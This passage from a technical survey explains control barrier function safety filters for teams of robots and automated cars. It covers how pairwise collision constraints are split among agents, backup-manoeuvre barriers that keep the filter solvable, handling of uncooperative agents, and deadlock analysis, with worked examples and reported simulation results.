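Unequal shares move the loss elsewhere. Suppose A receives a fraction $\theta$ of the budget, so that $v_A\le 2\theta$ and $v_B\le 2(1-\theta)$. With $\theta=1$, A may drive at 2 m/s, but then B may not approach at all, even when A is standing still. Every fixed share excludes some safe pair of speeds. (Dividing a shield into one action mask per agent has a similar cost.)

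### Shares in proportion to acceleration limits

Robots that control their acceleration need a barrier that includes speed. An earlier paper by the same three authors, *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016), uses the stopping distance. Let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the robots' acceleration limits, $A=a_i+a_j$ their sum, $d$ the distance between them and $\Delta v=v_i-v_j$ their relative velocity. The barrier is

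$$h_{ij}=\sqrt{2A\,(d-D_s)}+n_{ij}\cdot\Delta v.$$

The square root is the highest speed of approach from which the pair can still stop in time if both brake fully. The second term is minus the actual speed of approach. The two warehouse robots that avoid a collision only if both brake are 5 metres apart and driving towards each other at 2 m/s each. With $A=2$ m/s² and $D_s=1$ metre, their barrier is $\sqrt{2\cdot2\cdot4}-4=0$, so they are on the edge of this safe set.

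The paper allows the barrier to fall at a rate of up to $\gamma h^3$, where $\gamma$ is a positive constant. Differentiating turns this into a requirement on the acceleration with which the robots move apart:

$$n_{ij}\cdot(u_i-u_j)\ \ge\ b_{ij}=-\gamma h_{ij}^3-\frac{A\,n_{ij}\cdot\Delta v}{\sqrt{2A(d-D_s)}}-\frac{\|\Delta v\|^2-(n_{ij}\cdot\Delta v)^2}{d}.$$

The middle term is positive when the robots approach each other, because a shrinking gap lowers the highest speed from which they can stop in time. The last term relaxes the requirement when they move sideways past each other.

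One way to divide the requirement is in proportion to the acceleration limits:

$$n_{ij}\cdot u_i\ \ge\ \frac{a_i}{a_i+a_j}\,b_{ij},\qquad -n_{ij}\cdot u_j\ \ge\ \frac{a_j}{a_i+a_j}\,b_{ij}.$$

The reason for this choice is clearest when two robots approach head-on at the edge of the safe set, where $h_{ij}=0$. The formula then gives $b_{ij}=a_i+a_j$, so each robot's share equals its own maximum braking. The robots in the paper's hardware test had limits of 2.0 and 0.5 m/s². An equal split would have required 1.25 m/s² from each, more than twice the slower robot's limit.

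Wu, Ghoreishi and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams*, prove the general version for robots with a separate acceleration limit along each axis. If the filter never overestimates a robot's braking ability, some action satisfies any one of the robot's pair constraints wherever the barrier is nonnegative. If the filter overestimates it, no action satisfies the constraint at some states on the boundary of the safe set. The theorem covers only one constraint at a time, but a robot with several neighbours has to satisfy several at once.

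In the 2016 paper, a designer can apply the proportions by splitting $b_{ij}$ as above, by splitting the rate at which the barrier may fall, or by using a hybrid of the two. All three methods need the robot's own limit and the neighbour's relative position and velocity. The first two also need the neighbour's acceleration limit, which a robot would have to receive by message or look up after recognising the neighbour's type. The paper lists the hybrid as needing no data about the neighbour, although the neighbour's acceleration limit appears in its formula too. The hybrid is usable because the paper proves that an estimate can replace the true limit as long as it is never too high. Each robot starts by assuming the lowest limit in the fleet and raises its estimate when it sees the neighbour accelerate harder. Sensor noise that exaggerates the neighbour's acceleration could push the estimate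 above the true limit, and the proof would then no longer apply.

Robots may also use different values of $\gamma$. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt show that the two local constraints of the hybrid add up to the joint constraint, with an average $\gamma$ weighted by the acceleration limits. In simulation, a robot with a larger $\gamma$ than its neighbour drove straight to its goal while the neighbour went round it, and a robot with a smaller $\gamma$ gave way. A designer can use this to give some robots priority, as ambulances have in traffic.

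For the hardware test, three small Khepera robots and one larger, slower Magellan had to swap places across a rectangle. The Magellan pushed forward while the small robots turned aside, and all four reached their destinations. An overhead motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the test did not depend on the robots' own sensors. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a testbed where outside researchers remotely run their own control programs on small robots. The testbed uses safety barrier certificates to stop those programs from causing collisions between robots, and in one demonstration ten robots swapped positions with the certificates active.

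### Why a robot can ignore distant ones

A pair constraint cannot bind when the robots are far enough apart, and the barrier determines how far that is. If both robots accelerate straight at each other, their accelerations lower $h_{ij}$ at a rate of $a_i+a_j$. While $h_{ij}\ge0$, the shrinking gap adds at most the same rate, so $h_{ij}$ falls no faster than $2(a_i+a_j)$. The constraint therefore holds automatically whenever $\gamma h_{ij}^3\ge2(a_i+a_j)$.

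The robots' top speeds, $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$, limit how fast they can approach each other. Combining this with the formula for $h_{ij}$ gives the radius within which robot $i$ has to consider others:

$$D_s+\frac{1}{2(a_i+a_{\min})}\left(\sqrt[3]{\frac{2(a_i+a_{\min})}{\gamma_i}}+\beta_i+\beta_{\max}\right)^2,$$

where $a_{\min}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ are the lowest acceleration limit and the highest top speed among the other robots. The paper's simulated team mixes small robots (1.2 m/s²) with a large one (0.6 m/s²), all with a top speed of 0.6 m/s. If the minimum separation is 0.6 metres and $\gamma=1$, a small robot can ignore everything more than 2.7 metres away. With $\gamma=10$ the radius is 1.6 metres.

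Because the robots stay a minimum distance apart, only a limited number fit inside this radius. The number of constraints a robot handles depends on how crowded its surroundings are, so adding robots on the far side of the warehouse does not add to its constraints. The robot's sensors must reach at least as far as the radius.

### Choosing the shares to suit the situation

Fixed shares can give a robot constraints that it cannot satisfy together, even when its neighbours could easily take on more of them. Suppose robot B stands in a narrow aisle while A approaches from the left and C from the right, and each pair's constraint requires the two robots to accelerate away from each other at a combined rate of at least 1 m/s². Under an equal split, B must accelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more to the right to get away from A and to the left to get away from C, which is impossible however powerful its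 motors are. If A and C instead take full responsibility for their constraints with B, each brakes at 1 m/s² and B stays where it is. Dividing the constraints in proportion to acceleration limits does not help, because B still gets a positive share of both.

Sah and Keshavan (2026), in *Exact Feasibility Certification and Optimal Responsibility Allocation for Multi-Robot CBF Safety Filters*, compute the shares afresh at every control step. Let $b_k$ be what constraint $k$ requires, $G_{k,i}u_i$ robot $i$'s contribution to it, and $\theta_{k,i}$ robot $i$'s responsibility share. For robots whose action limits form a box or another shape with flat sides, the best shares solve a linear program:

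$$\max_{t,\theta,u}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad G_{k,i}u_i-\theta_{k,i}b_k\ge t,\quad \sum_i\theta_{k,i}=1,\quad \theta_{k,i}\ge0,\quad u_i\in U_i.$$

Here $t$ is the smallest margin by which any robot can satisfy its share of any constraint. If the largest achievable $t$ is nonnegative, every robot can satisfy all its shares. The computer then broadcasts the shares, and each robot solves its own small QP to stay close to its nominal action. The shares can change at every step without endangering safety, because the robots' conditions still sum to the joint barrier condition as long as the shares add up to one and each robot meets its own.

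The tests used crowded teams of 6 to 12 simulated vehicles that could accelerate only in the direction they were facing. Starting positions and goals were random points in a square 5.2 metres wide. For teams whose vehicles had different acceleration limits, the table gives the percentage of control steps at which a filter found no action that satisfied its constraints:

| Way of dividing the constraints | 6 vehicles | 12 vehicles | All team sizes |
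|---|---|---|---|
| None (centralised filter) | 5.7 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Equal shares | 28.9 | 68.4 | 51.0 |
| Shares by capability | 23.9 | 68.0 | 49.2 |
| Optimised shares | 6.3 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

Vehicles violated the required separation in 118 of 160 runs when the constraints were divided equally, 121 when they were divided by capability, and 24 when the division was optimised. Most of the violations in this experiment therefore came from how the constraints were divided. The absolute figures are harder to generalise, because Sah and Keshavan built their barrier from the distance with a high-order chain, which does not account for limited acceleration, and have not tested the method on hardware.

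Optimised shares bring back much of what decentralisation was meant to avoid. The messages to the robots are short, but the linear program needs the joint state, so someone has to collect all the positions and velocities first. In some states, the centralised filter also has a solution when no split does. For example, if A has to move towards B to escape a third robot, B may be able to retreat fast enough to satisfy the pair's barrier condition. No share between 0 and 1 allows this, because A's contribution is negative and B has to contribute more than the whole requirement.

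In other states even the centralised filter fails. Wu and colleagues prove that, once three robots interact, there are states in which every pair barrier is positive and a collision is nevertheless unavoidable. Suppose, for example, that B stands still in the aisle while A and C drive towards it at 2.9 m/s from 5 metres away on either side, and that all three have an acceleration limit of 1 m/s² and a minimum separation of 1 metre. The barriers are 1.1 m/s for each pair that includes B and 0.2 m/s for A and C. But A and C each need 4.2 metres to stop, which leaves them 1.6 metres apart, and B needs 2 metres between them. Each barrier that includes B is calculated as if B could move away from one robot without approaching the other.

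The filter's objective can also allocate responsibility. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) keeps the joint constraint whole and uses weights to determine how far each agent departs from its desired action. Suppose that in the two-robot example A wants to drive at 2 m/s and B at 1 m/s, so together they must give up 1 m/s. If the objective weights A's deviations three times as heavily as B's, A gives up 0.25 m/s and B gives up 0.75 m/s. This method excludes no safe pair of speeds, but whoever solves the problem needs to know both desired actions.

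### Agreeing on a split by message

Robots can also negotiate the shares among themselves. In the two-robot example, replace the fixed limits with

$$v_A\le 1+z,\qquad v_B\le 1-z.$$

The extra variable $z$ cancels when the limits are added, so every value is safe. If A wants to drive at 2 m/s and B wants to wait, they can agree on $z=1$, which allows both. Researchers in distributed optimisation call $z$ a mismatch variable. Cheng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety-Critical Control of Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Communication Topologies*, note that such variables keep every action the original problem permits, whereas a fixed local split may be more restrictive.

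Each robot needs only its own data and messages from its neighbours, but those messages must arrive quickly. The paper's method adjusts the mismatch variables much faster than the robots move, and the proof relies on this. The robots must also use the same value of $z$ at the same time. If A already acts on $z=1$ while B still acts on $z=0$, they may approach each other at a combined 3 m/s, which is 1 m/s more than the barrier allows.

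Another difficulty is that the filtered action could jump when two robots move into or out of radio range, because the link's variables enter or leave their local problems. The invariance theorem requires the action to vary continuously. Cheng and colleagues therefore multiply each link's influence by a truncation function that falls smoothly to zero as the distance between the robots approaches the communication range, so a link has no effect when it forms or breaks.

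The controller from Cheng and colleagues also keeps the network connected, which is a safety condition on the whole team. Garg and colleagues describe the usual test for connectivity. A network is connected exactly when the second-smallest eigenvalue of its Laplacian, a matrix built from the list of links, is positive. Cheng and colleagues prove that their controller avoids collisions, preserves connectivity and brings the team to its target region, and they support this with numerical simulations.

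### Agents that do not cooperate

Splitting the constraint guarantees safety only if every agent keeps to its share. Suppose B in the two-robot example is instead a pedestrian who may walk towards A at up to 1.5 m/s. A must allow for that full speed by itself, so its limit is $v_A\le 2-1.5=0.5$ m/s, compared with 1 m/s when B cooperates. Once the margin is below 1.5 metres, A has to back away.

Wu and colleagues apply the same idea to acceleration. Their filter sets the combined braking capability of a robot and a person to the robot's acceleration limit minus the person's, and the robot enforces the whole constraint. If the robot's limit is 2 m/s² and the person's is 1 m/s², the combined capability is 1 m/s², compared with 4 m/s² for two such robots. The method requires a known bound on the person's acceleration that is lower than the robot's limit. In the paper's simulated warehouse, where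 people ignored the robots, separation violations still occurred in 20–70% of episodes, depending on the scenario. Each violation followed a conflict in which a robot could satisfy any one of its constraints but not all of them together.

A robot may not even see the person it has to avoid. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions*, let the robots pool what they know. Each robot runs an observer, a program that estimates the state of every other agent. If $x$ is the true state of one such agent and $y_i$ is robot $i$'s estimate of it, the estimate changes at the rate

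$$\dot y_i=f(y_i)-k_i\Big[\sum_{j\in N_i}(y_i-y_j)+s_i\,(y_i-x)\Big],$$

where $N_i$ contains the robots with which $i$ communicates, and $s_i$ is 1 if robot $i$ can observe the agent directly and 0 otherwise.

The first term predicts how the agent would move if it took no action. The bracket pulls the estimate towards the neighbouring robots' estimates and, where possible, towards the true state. The factor $k_i$ is a gain that the observer adjusts as it runs. If only one robot can see a pedestrian, its information about that pedestrian still spreads through the team. The error stays bounded but may not reach zero, because the pedestrian's next move is unknown.

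Each robot then evaluates the barrier using its own state and its estimates of the others' states, and subtracts a time-varying correction. This reconstructed barrier involves no other robot's action, and the correction makes it strict enough that satisfying it also satisfies the original. The controllable robots compensate for the uncontrollable agents.

The method relies on demanding assumptions. The communication network must be connected, at least one robot must observe each uncontrollable agent, and the team must start strictly inside the safe set. Every robot must also know the current value of the original barrier. For a single pair, this value is the measured distance, but it is harder to obtain when the barrier depends on agents that the robot cannot sense. The paper's definition of the barrier does not limit the robots' actions, so the compensation could require more acceleration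 than a real machine can produce. The evidence for the method is a proof and a simulation.

### Agents that join and leave

When a car joins the end of a platoon, the filter gains new constraints, which the car may already be violating. If the car arrives fast, no action can restore the required distance at once, so an ordinary filter has no solution. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) therefore aims for recoverable safety, which means that the team stays in the safe set if it can and returns to it if something has pushed it out.

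Their functions have the opposite sign from the barriers above: $h_\ell$ is zero when agent $\ell$ is safe and grows with the danger. Requiring every $h_\ell$ to fall at each step would be too strict, since a safe car may have to give up some of its own distance so that another can recover. The paper's structured CBFs allow this. For each agent there must be an action that achieves

$$h_\ell(x_\ell^+)-h_\ell(x_\ell)\ \le\ -\Delta h_\ell(x_\ell)+\beta_\ell,\qquad \sum_\ell\beta_\ell\le0,$$

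where $x_\ell^+$ is the agent's next state and $\Delta h_\ell$ is positive whenever the agent is unsafe. A positive $\beta_\ell$ lets one agent's danger rise, but the others have to make up for it, so the total still falls. When all agents are safe, each must be able to remain so.

These functions alone would cover only a small set of states, so the filter adds prediction. At each step, the agents plan a fixed number of steps ahead and minimise the total violation along the plan, with a heavy weight on any violation remaining at the end. A second optimisation then finds actions as close as possible to the nominal ones without exceeding this minimum violation. The agents can solve both problems by exchanging planned trajectories with their neighbours over several rounds. In a simulated platoon, the first problem took 15 rounds on average.

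A protocol determines whether an agent may join or leave. The affected agents recompute their structured CBFs, and the team solves the planning problem once for the new arrangement. The protocol allows the change if the violation at the end of the plan is small enough to guarantee recovery and no earlier violation exceeds any agent's tolerance. The team can check the first condition with one sum over all agents, or with stricter local limits that don't require the sum.

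Ohnemus and colleagues tested the filter on four miniature race cars. Three drove as a platoon at about 0.5 m/s, although their nominal controllers targeted 1.5 m/s. The cars had to stay 0.8 to 1.4 metres apart. The fourth approached from behind at high speed and joined the platoon shortly before it would have hit the last car. Later the leader left, stopped beside the track and rejoined at the back in the same way. Both times the cars broke the distance and speed limits for a while, but they did not collide and returned to safe driving.

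The experiment supports the claim about recovery more than the claims about distribution and admission. Because there were so few cars, the researchers used centralised solvers. To create extreme situations, they also switched off the admission protocol and accepted every request. They report that both of the protocol's checks would have passed when the cars joined, but its guarantee requires structured CBFs designed to respect the agents' tolerance limits, and they had not designed theirs that way.

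## Keeping the barrier filter solvable and the agents moving

A barrier filter fails when its condition requires more than the motors and brakes can deliver. The QP then has no solution, and the invariance theorem no longer applies. Suppose the car with 5 m/s² brakes drives at 10 m/s towards a stopped vehicle, and its filter acts every 0.1 seconds. The barrier is the gap, and the discrete condition with $\lambda=0.5$ lets it shrink by up to half in each step. At constant speed the car covers 1 metre per step, so the condition requires no braking until the gap is about 2 metres, but the car needs 10 metres to stop. One step later, with 1 metre left, even full braking cannot satisfy the condition.

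A smaller $\lambda$ makes the filter intervene earlier. At 10 m/s, $\lambda=0.05$ is the largest value that never requires the car to brake harder than 5 m/s², and the car starts to brake at 20 metres, twice its stopping distance. At 20 m/s, $\lambda$ must drop to 0.025, but then a car driving at 5 m/s has to start braking 20 metres away, although it can stop in 2.5 metres.

This filter lacks recursive feasibility, the guarantee that if it can find a safe action now, it can find one at every later step. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Chen, Jankovic and colleagues, 2021) describes two common ways to avoid the problem in theory. One is to assume that the actuators have no limits. The other is to treat velocity as the action, as in the example of two robots on a line. These assumptions are much the same, since changing velocity instantly takes infinite force. They may be acceptable for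 slow robots, but not for a car in traffic.

### What slack does to the guarantee

Many filters avoid an unsolvable QP by adding a slack variable $s\ge 0$ to the condition,

$$h(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,h(x_k)-s,$$

and a heavy penalty on $s$ to the objective. The QP then always has a solution. But whenever $s$ is positive, the action breaks the original condition, and the induction that kept the margin nonnegative stops at that step. When the car is 1 metre from the obstacle, full braking with a slack of just under half a metre solves the relaxed QP, and the car crashes during the next step.

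In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) measured how often filters needed slack in dense simulated traffic. Filters with a one-step condition needed it in 18–59% of steps, and every collision under these filters followed a step in which the QP was infeasible.

### Using a fallback manoeuvre as the barrier

A backup CBF follows the recipe that takes the worst moment of a fixed evasive manoeuvre, here called the backup policy, as the barrier. It predicts only the next $T$ seconds, so it also needs a condition on the final state. Chen and colleagues define it as

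$$h(x)=\min\Big\{\min_{0\le t\le T} h_C\big(\phi(t,x)\big),\ h_S\big(\phi(T,x)\big)\Big\},$$

where $\phi(t,x)$ is the state after $t$ seconds of the backup policy. The function $h_C$ is the ordinary safety margin, and $h_S$ is nonnegative in a small set where the machine can certainly remain, such as standing still. So $h(x)\ge 0$ means that the backup policy would avoid every danger for $T$ seconds and end in the small set.

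The filter imposes the barrier condition on the predicted margin at every future moment, not only the worst one. If the machine follows the backup policy now, it stays on the predicted path, so the predicted margin at each fixed moment stays constant, and a constant nonnegative margin satisfies the condition. The condition at the end of the prediction also holds, provided that the backup policy keeps the machine inside the small set and the designer has chosen a suitable $\alpha$. The QP therefore has a solution at every state with $h(x)\ge 0$.

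In practice, the onboard computer checks a finite number of moments along the predicted path. A longer horizon $T$ can only enlarge the safe set, but the backup policy still limits its size. If the policy only brakes, the filter excludes states from which the machine could escape only by swerving. Chen and colleagues compared their safe sets with those from more exhaustive methods and found that a good backup policy often comes close to the largest possible set. Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, the standard exhaustive method for nonlinear systems, typically cannot handle more than four state variables.

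The basic method also assumes that the model and the state are known exactly. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) works with estimated model parameters, and *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) allows for errors in the state estimate.

### Predicting every vehicle to a standstill

For connected cars, Xu and colleagues extend the prediction until every vehicle has stopped, so the designer doesn't need a fixed horizon or a special final set. In their backup policy, each car brakes as hard as it can while steering along the centre line of its route. This policy always stays within the car's limits, depends only on the car's own state and route, and stops the car within a known number of steps. A car travelling at 50 km/h and braking at 6 m/s² stops within 26 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

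Each safety constraint $e$ concerns either a lane boundary or a pair of cars, and $h_e$ is its margin. The cars are rectangles and the lane boundaries are chains of straight segments, as on the digital map, so the filter does not have to surround a car with a larger circle. The backup value is the smallest margin along the prediction:

$$B_e(x)=\min_{1\le t\le N} h_e\big(\phi_t(x)\big),$$

where $\phi_t(x)$ is now the state after $t$ steps of the backup policy. The certified set contains the states that are safe now and in which every $B_e$ is nonnegative. The filter, which the paper calls the backup-horizon CBF, requires

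$$B_e(x_{k+1})\ \ge\ (1-\lambda)\,B_e(x_k).$$

For the car at 10 m/s, $B_e$ is the gap that would remain after a full stop. At constant speed, $B_e$ falls by 1 metre per step, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the filter requires braking once $B_e$ drops below 2 metres. The car is then about 12 metres from the obstacle, rather than 2.

To prove recursive feasibility, suppose the state is in the certified set and every car applies the backup action for one step. The new prediction is the old one without its first position. A minimum over fewer positions cannot be lower, so no $B_e$ falls and the condition holds. The backup action therefore satisfies all constraints at once and is always admissible. Any other action that satisfies the condition also keeps every $B_e$ nonnegative, so the next state is also in the certified set and the same argument applies. Thus no car hits another or a lane boundary at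 any sampling instant.

Checking all constraints along the same manoeuvre excludes the conflicts that ordinary pair barriers allow. In the example of the robot caught between two others in an aisle, all the pair barriers were positive, but a prediction of full braking shows the two moving robots stopping 0.8 metres from the middle one. This is less than the required metre, so that state is not in the certified set.

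### Why half shares fail over a finite step

The condition for a pair of cars still depends on both actions, and each car has to choose its own. An equal split is exact in continuous time because the chain rule gives the rate of change of a pair barrier as a sum with one term per agent:

$$\dot h_{ij}=\nabla_{x_i}h_{ij}\cdot\dot x_i+\nabla_{x_j}h_{ij}\cdot\dot x_j.$$

If each agent keeps its own term above half the limit, the sum is above the limit. But over a finite step, the change in distance when both agents move is not the sum of the changes when each moves alone.

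Suppose two robots on an east–west line would stop 3 metres apart if both braked, and the pair condition lets them reduce this to 2 metres. Under the half split, each robot must stay 2.5 metres from the other's predicted stopping point. Each picks an action that takes it 0.7 metres towards the other and 1 metre north. This puts it $\sqrt{2.3^2+1^2}\approx 2.51$ metres from the other's predicted stopping point, so both actions pass. But because both robots move north, their northward steps cancel and they end up 1.6 metres apart, which is less than the 2 metres the pair condition allows.

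Xu and colleagues solve this with "corner budgets", which measure both movements along a direction fixed in advance. In the example, each robot may come at most 0.5 metres closer along the east–west line, however far it moves north or south. The gap along that line is then at least 2 metres, and the true distance cannot be smaller than that gap.

For cars, the direction at prediction step $t$ is the unit vector $n_t$ that points from car $j$ to car $i$ along the shortest line between their backup predictions. Let $\bar d_t$ be the length of that line and $\varepsilon$ the required clearance. The pair has a budget of

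$$\eta_t=\bar d_t-\varepsilon-(1-\lambda)B_{ij}(x_k).$$

Every corner $q$ of car $i$'s predicted rectangle must satisfy

$$n_t\cdot q-\min_c n_t\cdot\bar q_c\ \ge\ -\rho_{ij}\,\eta_t,$$

where $\bar q_c$ are the corners of the same car in its backup prediction and $\rho_{ij}$ is its share of the budget. In other words, no corner may reach further towards the other car than the backup prediction does, plus the car's share. Car $j$ obeys the mirrored condition with the share $\rho_{ji}=1-\rho_{ij}$.

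Both cars calculate the same budgets from one broadcast of states and routes per step. A car's backup action satisfies that car's inequalities whatever the others do, and if every car satisfies its inequalities, the team stays in the certified set. This holds for any shares that add up to one. In the paper, a car gets a larger share when the other is ahead of it, for example 81% of the budget when its centre is 15 metres behind the other car's. Like any fixed split, this one makes the filter reject some safe pairs of actions.

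These inequalities are nonlinear in the action because the cars turn. The filter therefore solves an approximate QP with slack to get a candidate action, then checks it against the exact inequalities without slack. If the candidate still fails after up to three repairs, the car applies its backup action. The slack does not weaken the guarantee, which depends only on the exact check.

### How the filters compared at run time

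Xu and colleagues tested the filters on ten deliberately unsafe policies, taken from an early stage of training. Each policy controlled 16 cars on a map of a real roundabout and 12 on a map of a real intersection, with three one-minute runs per map, for a total of 60 runs per filter. They counted a "fallback" each time a car switched to its backup action, and reported fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps (an agent-step is one car for one step).

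| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that left the certified set | Fallbacks per 1,000 agent-steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step condition, four published barrier designs | 0.25 to 1.22 | 60 of 60 | – |
| One-step condition, exact geometry | 0.61 | 60 of 60 | – |
| Earlier backup CBF, fixed horizon and half split | 0 | 14 of 60 | 3.3 |
| Backup-horizon CBF with half split | 0 | 4 of 60 | 4.7 |
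| Model predictive shielding | 0 | 0 of 60 | 65.7 |
| Backup-horizon CBF, centralised | 0 | 0 of 60 | 7.4 |
| Backup-horizon CBF with corner budgets | 0 | 0 of 60 | 3.3 |

The short look-ahead caused the collisions more than crude geometry did. Cars collided under the one-step filter even though it used their exact shapes, but none collided under a version of the backup-horizon filter that replaced each car with a rounded capsule. The capsules made that filter fall back about twice as often, at 6.9 times per 1,000 agent-steps.

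Outside the certified set, the backup manoeuvre would violate a margin, so the filter can no longer prove safety, though a collision is not inevitable. Under the half split, the agents left the set in four runs, which confirms that the split's error matters in practice, but luck or later corrections prevented collisions in all four.

Model predictive shielding, which replaces any action that would leave the backup unsafe, kept the guarantee in every run. It switched to the backup 20 times as often as the filter with corner budgets because it cannot make small adjustments to an unsafe action. Even so, 1.18 cars per second reached their destinations, compared with 1.20 under the filter with corner budgets and 0.87 without a filter. In these runs, the practical advantage of the filter with corner budgets over shielding was that it switched to the backup less often, not that it reduced collisions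 or noticeably sped up traffic.

The centralised version was no safer than the decentralised one, and its throughput was no higher, at 1.21 cars per second. It fell back to braking more often because it switched both cars in a pair when their constraint failed the exact check, whereas each car in the decentralised version switched only itself.

The team that designed the new filter also ran the comparison, although it tuned the settings of every competitor. The simulator moved the cars with the same equations that the filter used to predict their motion, so the zeros in the table are a check on the software and the theorem, but do not measure how well the filter performs when its model is wrong.

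### What the proof takes for granted

The guarantee requires an exact model, reliable communication without delay, and the cooperation of every vehicle. The team must also start in the certified set, and the joint state must remain in it when another car appears. The required clearances in the experiments were 10 centimetres between cars and 2 centimetres from lane boundaries. At 50 km/h, a message that arrives 0.1 seconds late describes a position 1.4 metres behind the true one, which is far more than either clearance. A driver who ignores the filter also invalidates the guarantee, because the predictions assume that everyone would brake if necessary. Xu and colleagues leave pedestrians, cyclists, mixed traffic and laboratory tests to future work.

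Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation*, prove a similar result for robots that brake and turn differently. Their filter mixes each robot's candidate action with its backup action:

$$u_i(\mu)=u_i^{\text{backup}}+\mu\,(u_i^{\text{cand}}-u_i^{\text{backup}}).$$

It tries values of $\mu$ from 1 down to 0 and uses the first that keeps the actions within the robots' limits and leaves every pair able to brake safely afterwards. All robots in a connected group of neighbours must use the same $\mu$. When each of 30 robots chose its own, 26 of 50 trials included a pair of robots whose actions passed their individual checks but failed the safety test together. The half split fails for the same reason. Sharing one value prevented these failures, but it increased full braking from 0.7% to 8.6% of the steps in which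 robots had close neighbours.

In 150 simulated trials with 10, 20 or 30 robots, the filter never let a pair violate the required separation. With 10 robots, 98.0% reached their goals within the 50 simulated seconds, but with 30, 85.6% did. With 30 robots and no backup check, 90.2% arrived, but 86% of the trials contained a violation. An earlier backup CBF had violations in 84% of the trials with 30 robots, although it avoided all collisions in the car experiments. These last two results are compatible because the implementations, vehicles and measures of failure differ, but neither is a fair summary of backup CBFs in general.

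### Safe and stuck

A filter can keep agents safe but motionless forever. Garg and colleagues distinguish safety, which means nothing bad ever happens, from liveness, which means something good eventually happens, such as every robot reaching its goal. They list guaranteeing both as an open problem in the field. Recursive feasibility does not help with liveness, because the action it guarantees may be to remain stopped.

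In the simplest deadlock, two robots meet head-on in open space, each with its goal behind the other. If the robots and goals all lie on one line, each robot's nominal action points straight at the other robot. The filter changes that action as little as possible, so it shortens the action without adding sideways movement. The robots slow down and stop at the minimum separation. They stay there, even though every QP has a solution, because their policies keep outputting forward actions and the filters keep reducing them to zero.

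Grover, Liu and Sycara (2019), in *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution for Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)*, analyse this case for robots with the stopping-distance barrier and shares in proportion to their acceleration limits. A robot is in deadlock if its velocity and filtered action are zero, but its nominal action is not and it has not reached its goal. The optimality conditions of the QP then give

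$$u_i^{\text{nom}}=\tfrac12\sum_k \mu_k\,(p_k-p_i),\qquad \mu_k\ge 0,$$

where $p_k$ is the position of neighbour $k$ and $\mu_k$ measures how strongly its constraint acts. The pull towards the goal exactly balances the push from the neighbours. The paper proves that two robots in deadlock are always exactly the minimum distance apart, on the edge of the safe set.

It also proves that the set of two-robot deadlocks has measure zero, so a randomly chosen state is almost certainly not one of them. In the experiments and simulations with wheeled robots, deadlock occurred only if the robots were perfectly aligned at the start. Real robots were so hard to align this precisely that the researchers started them in an artificial deadlock instead. Deadlock can still matter in practice, because a set of measure zero can attract trajectories from a large region around it. A later paper, *The Before,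 During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022), characterises controller settings, starting conditions and goals that invariably lead to deadlock.

Larger teams can also get stuck in many more ways. The 2019 paper counts the possible patterns of which robots block which, and finds 1 for two robots, 4 for three and 18 for four. Its lower bound on the number of patterns for $N\ge 3$ robots is $\tfrac12(N+1)(N-1)!$, which is almost two million for ten robots.

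### When a stopping point attracts the robot

Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that one robot and one round obstacle are enough for a deadlock that persists despite disturbances. They study the original form of the QP, which strictly enforces the barrier condition but treats reducing $V$ as a soft constraint, where $V$ is a control Lyapunov function that measures how far the robot is from its goal. For a robot that controls its own velocity, an equilibrium (a state that the controlled system never leaves) can appear on the obstacle's edge where the gradients of $V$ and $h$ are parallel, because the direct way to reduce $V$ then leads straight into the obstacle.

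Whether the robot stays there depends on the shape of $V$. In the paper's example, the goal is at the origin, and an obstacle of radius 1.5 is centred 3 units above it. The function is $V=3x_1^2+\tfrac12x_2^2$, which penalises sideways error much more than vertical error. At the top of the obstacle, $V$ is 10.1. If a disturbance pushes the robot half a unit sideways along the edge, $V$ rises to about 10.5, so the controller brings the robot back. With equal weights, $V=\tfrac12x_1^2+\tfrac12x_2^2$, the same push would lower $V$ from 10.1 to 9.9, and the robot would continue around the obstacle.

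This equilibrium is asymptotically stable, so the robot returns to it after any small disturbance. Even a robot that starts at $(4,4)$, well away from the obstacle, fails to reach the goal. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) locates all possible equilibria of such QPs for control-affine systems. A learned policy can stall in the same way, even without a function like $V$, wherever its nominal action pushes directly against the edge of the safe set and its actions on either side lead back to that point.

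### Ways out and their limits

The easiest remedy is a small random push, which works well for the two-robot deadlock because almost any sideways movement breaks the symmetry. But Grover and colleagues point out that the push itself can violate safety, and that the same controller then resumes and may lead the robots back into deadlock. At a stable equilibrium like the one at the top of the obstacle, a small push does not free the robot.

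Grover and colleagues' remedy has three phases. The ordinary filter runs until each robot detects that it has stopped short of its goal. The robots then circle around each other at exactly the minimum separation until they have exchanged places. Finally, the nominal controllers drive them to their goals without the filter. For two robots, the 2019 paper proves that the distance between them never shrinks in the last phase, provided the goals are further apart than the minimum separation and the controllers are overdamped, meaning the robots approach their goals without oscillating. It extends the method to three robots but leaves larger teams open because of the number of patterns. The 2022 paper develops a decentralised algorithm and proves it correct. The circling manoeuvre also needs space, so in an aisle too narrow for two robots to pass, someone has to decide which robot backs out.

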